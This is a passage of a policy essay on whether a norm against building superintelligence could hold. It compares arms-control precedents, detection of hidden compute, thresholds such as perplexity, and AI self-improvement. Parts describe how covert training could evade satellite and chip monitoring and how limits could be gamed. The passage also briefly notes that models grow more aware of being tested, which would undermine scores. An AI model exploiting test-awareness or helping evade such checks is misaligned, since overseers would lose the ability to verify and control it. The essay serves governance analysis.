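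But the protocol required little of its members. Armies can still dazzle an enemy temporarily, which often achieves the same thing, and they may use lasers for aiming even if these blind someone by accident. They may even use lasers to kill. The protocol forbids the use and transfer of blinding lasers, but not their development. A comparable bargain for AI would give governments most of what they want from superintelligence in another way. Aguirre hopes that specialised AI could do this, and perhaps it could for drug discovery, but it would offer less to a general who expects superintelligence to outthink every rival.

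Human cloning is the other case that campaigners cite. After Scottish researchers announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, UNESCO declared human reproductive cloning contrary to human dignity, and dozens of countries outlawed it. United Nations negotiations on a binding worldwide ban failed because governments disagreed about whether to also forbid cloning embryos for medical research. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The United States still has no federal law against reproductive cloning. Yet nobody has produced good evidence of a cloned child, even though Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018 with the technique that produced the sheep.

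The norm against human cloning has held for decades without inspectors or a treaty, even though a well-equipped laboratory might be able to do it. But people have had little reason to break the norm. Cloning is unreliable and dangerous to the child, infertile couples have better options, and no government expects a military advantage from it.

The gene-edited babies of 2018 put a related norm under more strain. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, edited embryos to try to make children resistant to HIV, and a woman gave birth to twin girls. Scientists widely agreed that it was far too early to try this. Several foreign researchers knew of the plan, and some advised against it, but none made it public. The public found out when a journalist discovered the trial and He announced the births. Other scientists condemned the work at once, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years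 in prison.

The norm was strong enough to ruin He Jiankui's career, but it did not stop his experiment because he expected admiration. The people who knew about it kept silent, which casts doubt on Miller's hope that friends and colleagues would report a forbidden AI project. Those who disapproved felt that saying so in private was enough. The secret came out so soon because He also wanted credit, whereas the staff of a defence laboratory would have orders not to seek any.

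### The conditions scholars name

Scharre and Lamberth sort past attempts at arms control by whether states wanted a ban and whether they could keep one. States want a ban when a weapon seems more horrible than useful. They can keep it if it clearly separates what is allowed from what is forbidden, their forces can comply in practice, they can see what others are doing, and only a few countries need to agree. In wartime, fear of retaliation keeps states complying. Whether the agreement is legally binding seems to make almost no difference. Formal inspection is not essential if states can observe one another in other ways.

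The lists by Crootof and Watts overlap with this one. Watts adds whether armies already rely on the weapon and whether military hospitals can treat the wounds it causes. Crootof adds pressure from campaigners and earlier rules on similar weapons, and finds that most failed bans covered extremely effective weapons that had no substitute.

Crootof and Watts have both applied their lists of conditions to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves. Crootof found that, of twelve conditions drawn from the two lists, only the strength of the campaign favoured a ban. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, also expected states to resist a ban, mainly because they could not yet tell how effective the weapons would be. Superintelligence is easier to ban in one respect, because no army depends on it yet. But armies did not depend on gas in 1914 either, and they tried it partly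 because they did not know what it could do.

| | Gas (1925 ban on use) | Nuclear weapons (use) | Blinding lasers | Reproductive cloning | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low military value | Against prepared armies | No | Yes, given substitutes | Yes | No, if it works as expected |
| Clear line | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Observable compliance | Use, but not stockpiles | Yes | Use, but not development | Only if someone talks | Partly |
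| Few necessary parties | Few had large stocks | Yes | Fairly few | No | For now |
| Fear of reply in kind | Strong between armed rivals | Strong between armed rivals | Some | None | Weak if the rival has complied |
| Little civilian value | Yes, as a weapon | Yes, as a weapon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shame outweighs prestige | Yes | For use, yes | Yes | Yes | Not yet |
| High cost of entry | Moderate | Yes | Moderate | No | Yes, but falling |
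| Did restraint hold? | Between great powers, not against the weak | Since 1945 | So far | So far, as far as anyone knows | Untested |

The norm against cloning has held despite several unfavourable entries in its column, so the conditions do not all count equally. A technology's low value can offset several unfavourable conditions. No case in the table shows shame alone stopping rival great powers from developing something they badly wanted.

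### Number of parties and cost of entry

In the working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions and rates AI the least favorable to restraint on every one: strategic value, separability of military and civilian uses, verification, reputational cost, barriers to entry, availability of substitutes, time to prepare, and how far economic and military motives coincide. Dasdan concludes that restraint will be harder to achieve for AI than it was for any of these weapons, which is the most pessimistic reading of the historical record among the sources here. Dasdan says the theory would be refuted if the major developers voluntarily and verifiably paused for at least a year.

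The score of eight out of eight overstates the case, because strategic value, separability and the coincidence of motives all largely reflect AI's usefulness to businesses as well as armies. Dasdan also scores biological weapons as observable, but says elsewhere that failures of verification have made the treaty against them largely ineffective.

Dasdan rates barriers to entry as "low", despite putting the cost of frontier development at hundreds of millions of dollars, because that cost is falling. Dasdan's example is DeepSeek, which reached frontier-level reasoning in early 2025 with much less computing than its rivals. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, similarly argues that others can copy many AI technologies quite easily once someone has borne the cost of innovation, so stigma would have to restrain more and more people.

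Dasdan's arguments about cost and the number of parties apply more to later developers than to the first. A prohibition on superintelligence has to stop the first developer, who would need the newest methods and enormous numbers of chips. Few organisations have these, and most of them answer to the US or Chinese government. At present, cost and the number of parties therefore make restraint easier than Dasdan allows. This will not last long if algorithms keep improving as fast as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's drafters assume.

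In the extreme case, restraint depends on only one party. Scharre and Lamberth describe how Japan all but gave up firearms for some 250 years after 1603. The shogunate had defeated its internal rivals and faced no serious threat from abroad, so it had little use for guns. Henry VIII of England also tried to restrict guns, but reversed course in 1543 when he went to war with France. The United States and China are in a position like Henry's because each faces a powerful rival.

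Not every state that can build a nuclear weapon does so. In 1963 John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Carl Robichaud, who directs grants on nuclear risk, writes in the magazine Asterisk that most governments weighed the costs and benefits and decided against the bomb. Inspection was weak in the early years of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Robichaud calls "more signal than barrier", and even today a state that cheated patiently would probably succeed. Robichaud thinks the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered more than anything else.

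Nuclear restraint is the best precedent for a development norm that survives poor verification, but it didn't depend on the norm alone. Suppliers restricted exports, and governments that considered cheating risked sanctions or air strikes. The United States and the Soviet Union protected allies who went without the bomb and pressured those who wavered. Nobody could offer the United States or China the same protection from a rival's superintelligence, because they are the countries that would normally provide it.

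### Civilian value

Poison gas had no civilian use that people would miss, and chemical companies could make dyes and fertiliser without filling shells with it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty went further by promising its members help with nuclear power in return for giving up nuclear weapons.

Prohibited uses of AI are harder to separate from permitted ones. Scharre and Lamberth compare a pledge of "no AI" in war to a late nineteenth-century pledge to fight without industrial technology. They think states could still agree to limit particular military uses, as earlier governments tried to restrict submarines without restricting their engines. Campaigners against superintelligence can't use that solution so easily, because they object to the general ability rather than one application of it.

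The cloning negotiations suggest that a ban might lose support if it also covers technology with civilian value. Almost every government was willing to forbid the birth of cloned babies, but the treaty failed because some also wanted to forbid a related technique that others hoped would cure diseases. National bans on reproductive cloning survived because they didn't depend on settling that argument. A ban on superintelligence that also covered medical or business software would probably lose supporters in the same way. A narrow definition would help avoid this, but it would also let developers get closer to building what is banned.

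Civilian profits also create opponents of a ban. No large industry stood to lose its main product when states renounced blinding lasers. McNamara points out that private companies have far more influence over AI safety than they ever had over nuclear arms control, and that the experts governments consult on AI are closer to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists were.

### Prestige and shame

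Dasdan argues that gas and nuclear weapons carry shame, while leading in AI brings prestige, so a country that holds back looks weak. This is a fair description of the present. McNamara notes that leaders of great powers often treat AI as a test of their standing, and cites Vladimir Putin's prediction that the leading AI power will dominate the world.

The comparison is unfair to AI, however, because AI is at an early stage, while campaigners had attacked the weapons for decades. After the First World War, the head of the US Chemical Warfare Service, Amos Fries, said gas was as sportsmanlike as machine guns. Canada, Australia and Sweden seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons in the early decades of the nuclear age. If Dasdan had filled in the table in 1955, nuclear weapons would have scored badly on reputation too. Prestige is therefore more a measure of how far a campaign has to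 go than a fixed obstacle to it.

Who leads the campaign for a taboo may also matter. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. One explanation for its failure is that the Soviet Union saw it as a way to make the American lead permanent. A taboo promoted mainly by the country with the best AI would invite the same suspicion. The nuclear taboo was more credible in this respect because states without the bomb pushed for it and the leading power resisted it.

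Hatz finds that these works stress much the same differences between the technologies as Kissinger and Allison did, and add that there is no agreement about AI's dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz argues that history can supply concepts, warnings and bold ideas without supplying a template. That is reasonable, but the review can't show that the lessons these works draw are right, because Hatz included only works that set out to draw lessons.

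AI has had no Hiroshima, which may be the most important of these differences for a taboo. Robichaud observes that the nuclear taboo formed after people had seen what the bomb did, and compares AI now to nuclear science in the 1930s, when anyone who warned of mushroom clouds sounded like a crank. Blinding lasers and cloning became shameful before there were any victims, but neither taboo required a government to give up something it wanted very much.

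## Whether development can be seen without inspectors

Soldiers under gas attack knew at once that somebody had broken the rule against using gas, but an army could stockpile it for years without its enemies being sure it was doing so. Developing superintelligence is more like stockpiling. Satellites can find most large data centres, but they can't show what the chips inside are computing, and a better algorithm may leave no outward trace until somebody releases a product that uses it.

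### Data centres

A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so 100,000 of the chips need about 130 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 100,000 American homes. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and the cooling equipment needed to remove it makes the building recognizable.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for around 10,000 H100s or the equivalent in other chips. A site of that size needs cooling equipment that normally serves much larger buildings. Smaller sites are much harder to detect because they can use the same equipment as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

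The evidence for that threshold is thin. It comes from one piece of open research, in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. It probably missed many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves, and developers have built more since. Still, a large intelligence agency could examine a few thousand buildings one by one. It could not do the same for every site above 0.1 megawatts, because there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres of at least that size, and millions of ordinary commercial buildings use about as much electricity as the smallest of them.

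Power use alone doesn't identify an AI site at any size. Data centres draw a steady current day and night, but so do cold stores, telephone exchanges, some factories and bitcoin mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. Jerry Kaplan was right that a building that uses a lot of power might be mining bitcoin. A foreign government also can't normally get a utility's billing records. It would have to combine what it knows about a site's power use with other clues, such as building permits, chip sales and informants.

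Chip sales are the most informative of these. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing resources, has traced the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s to the companies that own them, out of 20.2 million worldwide. It attributes another 1.1 million to China and the remaining 3.4 million to small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, which would put a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch AI has located buildings that hold only 15% of the total, although it looked only for the largest and most visible ones.

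Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an inspected slowdown, appears to assume much better visibility. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, it claims that about 99% of the relevant computing capacity is in large data centres that owners could declare. This is compatible with Epoch AI's 15%, because the 99% is what inspectors could check once owners had reported their sites, while the 15% is what outsiders have found without a duty to report.

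The remaining 1% of the 20.2 million chips, about 200,000, is also a lot of computing power. If they all worked together and each performed 10^15 useful operations a second, the optimistic rate used earlier for the draft treaty, they could complete 10^26 operations in about six days. Plan A predicts that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with projects that operate openly. Under a taboo on frontier development, though, there would be no open projects at the frontier, and a cheat would only have to get ahead of rivals who had stopped.

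All these findings assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten say that outsiders cannot rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They consider the detection of hidden sites under-studied, and much of the answer depends on what intelligence agencies can do when they combine their methods, a capability that is secret.

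### What the chips are doing

Even if a satellite finds a large building and sales records show that it is full of AI chips, a rival still has to work out whether those chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Most of the world's AI chips probably do not belong to a frontier project. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025. With the AI labs at Google and Meta included, the total was probably still under half.

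Outsiders can estimate how much capacity a site or a company has. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. Outsiders have a harder time finding out how a company divides its capacity between research, training and running finished models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives each of five leading developers a single estimate that covers all three.

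Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered whether outward signs such as power use could show what a set of chips is doing. They think this would probably be difficult if a well-resourced state were trying to deceive the observer. It might work if the state first gave the observer temporary access to its code, but that would be a form of inspection. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, partly because several smaller sites can train a model together. The factories are few and mostly in places friendly to the United States, so it would be easier for the United States to track chips without China's help than for China to do so without American help.

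Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made it clearer on 4 December 2026 how little outsiders know about training. He wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Some of these models were the most capable in the world when they came out. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, added that some models had used far less than 10^26, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

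Some outsiders had known they were guessing. Epoch AI labelled its estimate for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, "speculative", and gave a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations. On LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov had worked backwards from prices and chip types to guess that training models in the Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 operations. After Anthropic's announcement, Nesov halved the estimate of how many chips the training might have needed. Both estimates concern commercial models that anyone can buy and test, while analysts studying a secret model would have no prices or product to work from.

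Finished models can also stay hidden from outsiders. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that Kaplan's charts include three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic has not released. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude on sale. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had published a similar chart that included an unreleased model of its own. Neither company broke a rule, since developers normally finish and test a model before selling it. But a rival's estimate of progress would have been months out of date if it relied on the products on sale, and a state has to act on a secret advance within its response window.

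### Progress in algorithms

The clearest evidence of how hard it is to see algorithmic progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, study from inside how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and went through internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

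METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. But it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9 when it compared only Anthropic's models, and 1.4 when it included other developers' models. It also reported that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. METR was invited in and had access to the data but could not determine the rate of progress to within a factor of two, so a foreign intelligence service with a few intercepted emails is unlikely to do so.

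The public can't fully check the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is Coe and Vaynman's problem of inspections that reveal too much. In AI, a prohibition might make it worse, because a laboratory that published its algorithms to prove its compliance would also help anyone who wanted to violate the prohibition.

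Algorithmic progress is still not completely hidden. If a company's products suddenly improve although its data centres have hardly grown, outsiders can infer that its methods are better, which is roughly how analysts follow the industry now. This inference fails for a state project that sells nothing, where the better clues may come from the researchers themselves. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that few researchers can push the frontier forward, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them unnoticed. It would be suspicious if a group of well-known scientists suddenly went silent, at least while people still did most of the research.

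### How the visible footprint could shrink

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which drafted the treaty described earlier, and wants governments to keep the option of stopping AI development. *The Closing Window* describes changes that could take away that option without governments ever deciding to give it up. Several of these changes would also make secret development harder to detect.

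Most AI computing capacity is still in a relatively small number of large data centres, but the number of chips elsewhere is growing. Smuggled chips have no reliable sales records. Barnett warns that states expecting a prohibition might stockpile chips before it begins. This risk is particularly relevant to a taboo because campaigners expect to spend years building one, and a government that distrusted its rivals could use that time to stockpile.

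The compute needed for training also falls each year, by a factor of 3 on the draft treaty's estimate and by up to 60 on others that Barnett cites. A job that takes 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 in about two years at the slower rate, or in seven months at the faster one. A project that satellites could easily find would then have shrunk to the limit of what they can reliably detect. Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since people can't be made to forget a better method.

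Kaplan's statement suggests that this shrinkage is well advanced. The table shows Koopmanschap and Barten's findings alongside the time a site of each size would need to perform 10^26 operations, which is more than it took to train most of the 2026 Claude models. The times are based on 10^15 useful operations a second for each chip, and training might take two or three times as long in practice.

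| H100-equivalents | Power | Time for 10^26 operations | Visible if nobody hides it? | If somebody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 megawatts | 12 days | Yes | Difficult to hide, but outsiders can't rule it out |
| 10,000 | 10–13 megawatts | 4 months | Usually | Outsiders can't rule it out |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | 3 years | Seldom | Very hard to find |

A site near the limit of reliable detection could therefore train a model on the scale of most 2026 Claude models within a year, even at the slower rates. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this "really bad news" for proposed agreements that rely on monitoring computing. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A had assumed, so the slowdown could not last as long.

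Nesov replied that it depends on how much training the dangerous abilities take. Anthropic's statement covered only most of its models, so the strongest may have used more. Nesov guessed that even with this year's better methods, a model as capable as Claude Fable 5 would need about 10^26 operations. A superintelligent one would presumably need more, unless algorithms improved enough to make up the difference. Developers also run many experiments before the final training run, and Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A secret project with 10,000 chips would be much slower than the table implies if it had to make its own discoveries, but less so if it could copy published or stolen methods.

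The largest projects are becoming easier to see. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But the capacity needed to reach any given level of ability is shrinking, so a project that aims only for that level becomes harder to see. A taboo would have to deal with such projects, because if it stopped the open race, the remaining danger would come from somebody trying to reach a fixed level of ability with as few chips as possible.

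Detection also has to come early, before a state finishes training a forbidden model. A frontier model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but Barnett points out that it can then run on a cluster of only a few. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. After training, satellites can do little to find the copies, and even a government that deleted every copy could not prove it had done so.

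### What a state could choose to show

A state that refuses inspectors can still offer its own evidence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper is about the use of AI, but a government trying to show that it isn't developing superintelligence would have much the same problem. It would need to send a signal that a dishonest government would be unwilling or unable to copy.

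Private assurances are weak because anyone can give them. A public pledge is somewhat better because it puts the government's reputation at risk, especially under a taboo. But Patell and Guest describe a "power shift problem", in which a government that gained overwhelming power by breaking its pledge might no longer care what others thought of it. Officials may also be replaced or change their minds, so even a sincere pledge is a weak guarantee of what the government will do over the next decade.

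Spending money to look trustworthy doesn't solve this. A state that intends to cheat gains even more than an honest one from calming its rivals, so it will spend just as much. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about escrow, in which a state would deposit assets and get them back only if it kept its word. But the deposit would have to be enormous to outweigh what the state could gain by cheating, and governments have little experience with such schemes.

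Giving up capacity differs from spending money because it limits what a state can do, whatever its intentions. Two governments could each dismantle chips in the open, where the other's satellites could watch. How far this reassured them would depend on whether each knew how many chips the other had left. If a state dismantled 500,000 chips from a known stock of one million, its rival would know that 500,000 remained, but if the stock might have been two million, as many as 1.5 million could remain.

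Patell and Guest see a similar difficulty in trusting a state's guarantee about its AI. Rivals would have to believe that the known systems are as described and that no powerful unknown systems exist. They say that confirming the second might require relatively invasive checks, such as tracking large amounts of computing to rule out secret data centres. But they argue that rivals do not need certainty, and that several modest signals together might be enough to stop a worried government from acting drastically.

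Companies have begun to publish information of this sort. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't see what happens inside AI laboratories, and reports how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure of how well the company's models predict text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki as accepting that this gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI, but judging shared safety measures more urgent. If companies can publish this information while competing with each other, governments that had agreed to stop development might be able to do so too.

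Voluntary evidence is less reliable because the party under suspicion selects it. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible but left a different impression from the private one, and readers found out only because METR had seen both. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models in question posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

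### What "invisible" gets right and wrong

How visible AI development is depends largely on who is doing it. A country with few AI chips would have to buy or smuggle tens of thousands, find power for them and recruit people who know how to use them. Suppliers, foreign companies and neighbours' intelligence services would have many chances to notice. Development in such a country will therefore be mostly visible for as long as dangerous models need large clusters.

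The two rivals in the original example are in a different position, because each already has many large data centres that the other knows about. Either could run a forbidden project in one of these and describe the work as something else. Satellites are good at finding new sites, but this violation might not involve one.

Suppose a government initially thinks its rival is equally likely to be cheating or complying. If its intelligence services would detect nine in ten secret projects and they find none, it can be about 91% confident that the rival is complying. If they would detect only one in five, because the work is going on inside an ordinary data centre, finding none raises its confidence only from 50% to 56%. In the harsher version of Katzke and Futerman's example, where holding back alone meant falling under the rival's control, a state needed to be about 72% sure of the rival's compliance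 before restraint made sense. Good detection of hidden buildings would provide that confidence, but a state that was poor at detecting work inside ordinary data centres would also have to rely on informants, on what the rival chose to reveal, or on a belief that the rival's scientists would refuse.

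## Whether there is a recognisable act of violation

Scientists can refuse forbidden work only if they can tell that it is forbidden. Soldiers who released chlorine knew they were using gas. A gas attack happens on a particular day and in one place, and it leaves bodies, survivors and chemical traces, so people everywhere can condemn the same event. A nuclear explosion is even easier to recognise.

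Physical evidence also limits what the accused can argue. Germany claimed in 1915 that its gas canisters were not the projectiles that states had banned, but Ypres still became one of the best-known examples of a forbidden attack. When both sides in Syria denied using gas, they were disputing who had used it, not whether using it was wrong. With superintelligence, people may also dispute whether a violation has occurred.

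### A training run above a set size

A limit on the size of a training run applies well before any danger arises, because domestic officials can check the run's size from a company's plans. Foreign governments would have to estimate the size, and they might not agree on the limit. A company that repeated DeepSeek-R1's training run would violate the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty but stay below the threshold for the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill.

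Developers could also dispute which operations count towards the threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, sells it, and then uses another 8 × 10^24 to improve it. The model crosses a threshold of 10^25 only if the law counts both stages.

Exceeding an arbitrary limit can still carry a stigma if the limit stands for a wrong that people already recognise. Legal limits on drivers' blood alcohol are arbitrary too, but people know what a drunk driver is. They have no similar picture of a training run that uses 10^25 operations, and methods improve so fast that a run of that size produces a different kind of system each year.

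### A capability score

Campaigners care about what a system can do, and a test score seems to measure that more directly. Anyone with access to a model can test it and publish the result. But a test becomes less useful as models approach the highest possible score. When MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, was published in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that GPT-4 scored 86.4% and that GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results. GPT-4.1 would already have crossed a line set at 90%, while a model that answered every question correctly would still fall short of one set at 95%.

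A score also comes late, because a developer has to build a system before testing it.

Legislators have included capability thresholds in their definitions without naming a test. The September summary from Sanders and Casar covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across many domains. Models on sale in December 2026 are probably already superintelligent by that standard, because they write software, solve mathematical problems and pass exams better than most people do. But the summary doesn't specify which humans it means, so a company could reply that the law should compare its models with the best specialist in each field.

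Systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level count too, and people could also dispute what "easily" means. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 did about equally well in pre-training but scored 127 and 149 on an overall measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. If a court considered reinforcement learning an easy modification, a company could break the law with a model that fell well short of the line.

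The summary also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This criterion describes the danger itself, and nobody can safely run the test that would settle whether a system meets it.

| Text | Threshold | Do models of December 2026 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, preamble | Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
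| Sanders and Casar, summary | Matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks | Probably |
| Sanders-Casar bill as unveiled | Beats human performance in most domains or tasks | Depends on which humans and which tasks |
| British draft | Can neutralise or evade the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police | Probably not, though no safe test could settle it |

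A taboo based on the September summary would therefore already have been broken by a product that many people know to be useful. The nuclear taboo is strong partly because people expect something awful to follow if anyone breaks it, and harmless violations would weaken that expectation. In 2025 OpenAI argued for minimal extra regulation of AI at roughly that year's level of capability, and treated superintelligence as a separate matter. Campaigners need to draw a similar line, but at a level no developer has already passed.

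### Perplexity as a limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies compare their models by a more exact measure, perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

Suppose a model predicts a passage one word at a time and gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the next three words that actually appear. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that gave the same words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would have a perplexity of about 2.5. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is about 1.39 for the weaker model and 0.92 for the better one. When measured before reinforcement learning, this is called the pre-training loss.

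OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the logarithm of the models' perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear when this logarithm reaches around 0.68–0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but doesn't know what they will be. At that point, models would also be more aware of when someone is testing them, which would make capability scores less trustworthy. Pachocki wants developers to commit to not crossing common limits until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

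On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, built a broader proposal on this measure. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

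An advantage of perplexity over an exam score is that a developer can watch it fall during training and stop before it reaches the limit. Deciding where to set the limit is harder. If the limit on log perplexity were 0.05 below the best current model's value, companies would reach it in about four months at the recent rate of progress, but in more than two years at the earlier rate.

Kaplan of Anthropic welcomed the proposal in December but raised three objections, one of which is that its measure misses whatever a model learns in reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his example, in which GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although OpenAI released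 them almost three years apart.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. A limit that covered only pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which its models practise tasks, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

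Companies would have trouble even comparing their scores. Models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If a model treats a word as one token and gives it a probability of 1/4, its perplexity on that word is 4. If it splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its prediction is no better, but its perplexity falls to 2. Measuring perplexity per character would fix this, but the companies would still need a common test passage, and they could train their models on any passage they had all seen.

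Even so, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) conclude in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that such a limit would be good, but less good than other ways to slow development. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download and found that models with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, about half as fast as the best open models did. A limit might therefore halve the pace of progress at most, though Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies.

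It would be hard to base a taboo on perplexity, because only the developer sees the number, and news that a company has reached 0.67 is unlikely to turn an engineer's family against the work. Altman and Brockman also accept superintelligence up to a limit that can rise, whereas campaigners want people to be ashamed of building it at all.

### AI that improves its successors

Most people can understand, without any mathematics, the idea of an AI system building a more powerful version of itself. Kaplan writes that companies must avoid such self-improvement unless humans oversee it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The British draft law would make it a crime to intentionally automate AI research.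 A taboo on such self-improvement would apply before superintelligence exists, though perhaps not long before.

Self-improvement has no obvious beginning. Anthropic acknowledges that AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves. If AI's share of a company's research rose from 30% to 90% over two years, nobody could name the day the company broke the taboo. Kaplan's condition about human oversight makes the line clearer, but a manager could approve a thousand changes a day without reading them, and only employees would know that the oversight was nominal.

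The aim is also still respectable. The Decoder reports that OpenAI lists building an automated AI researcher among its three core goals.

### Public release and declared intention

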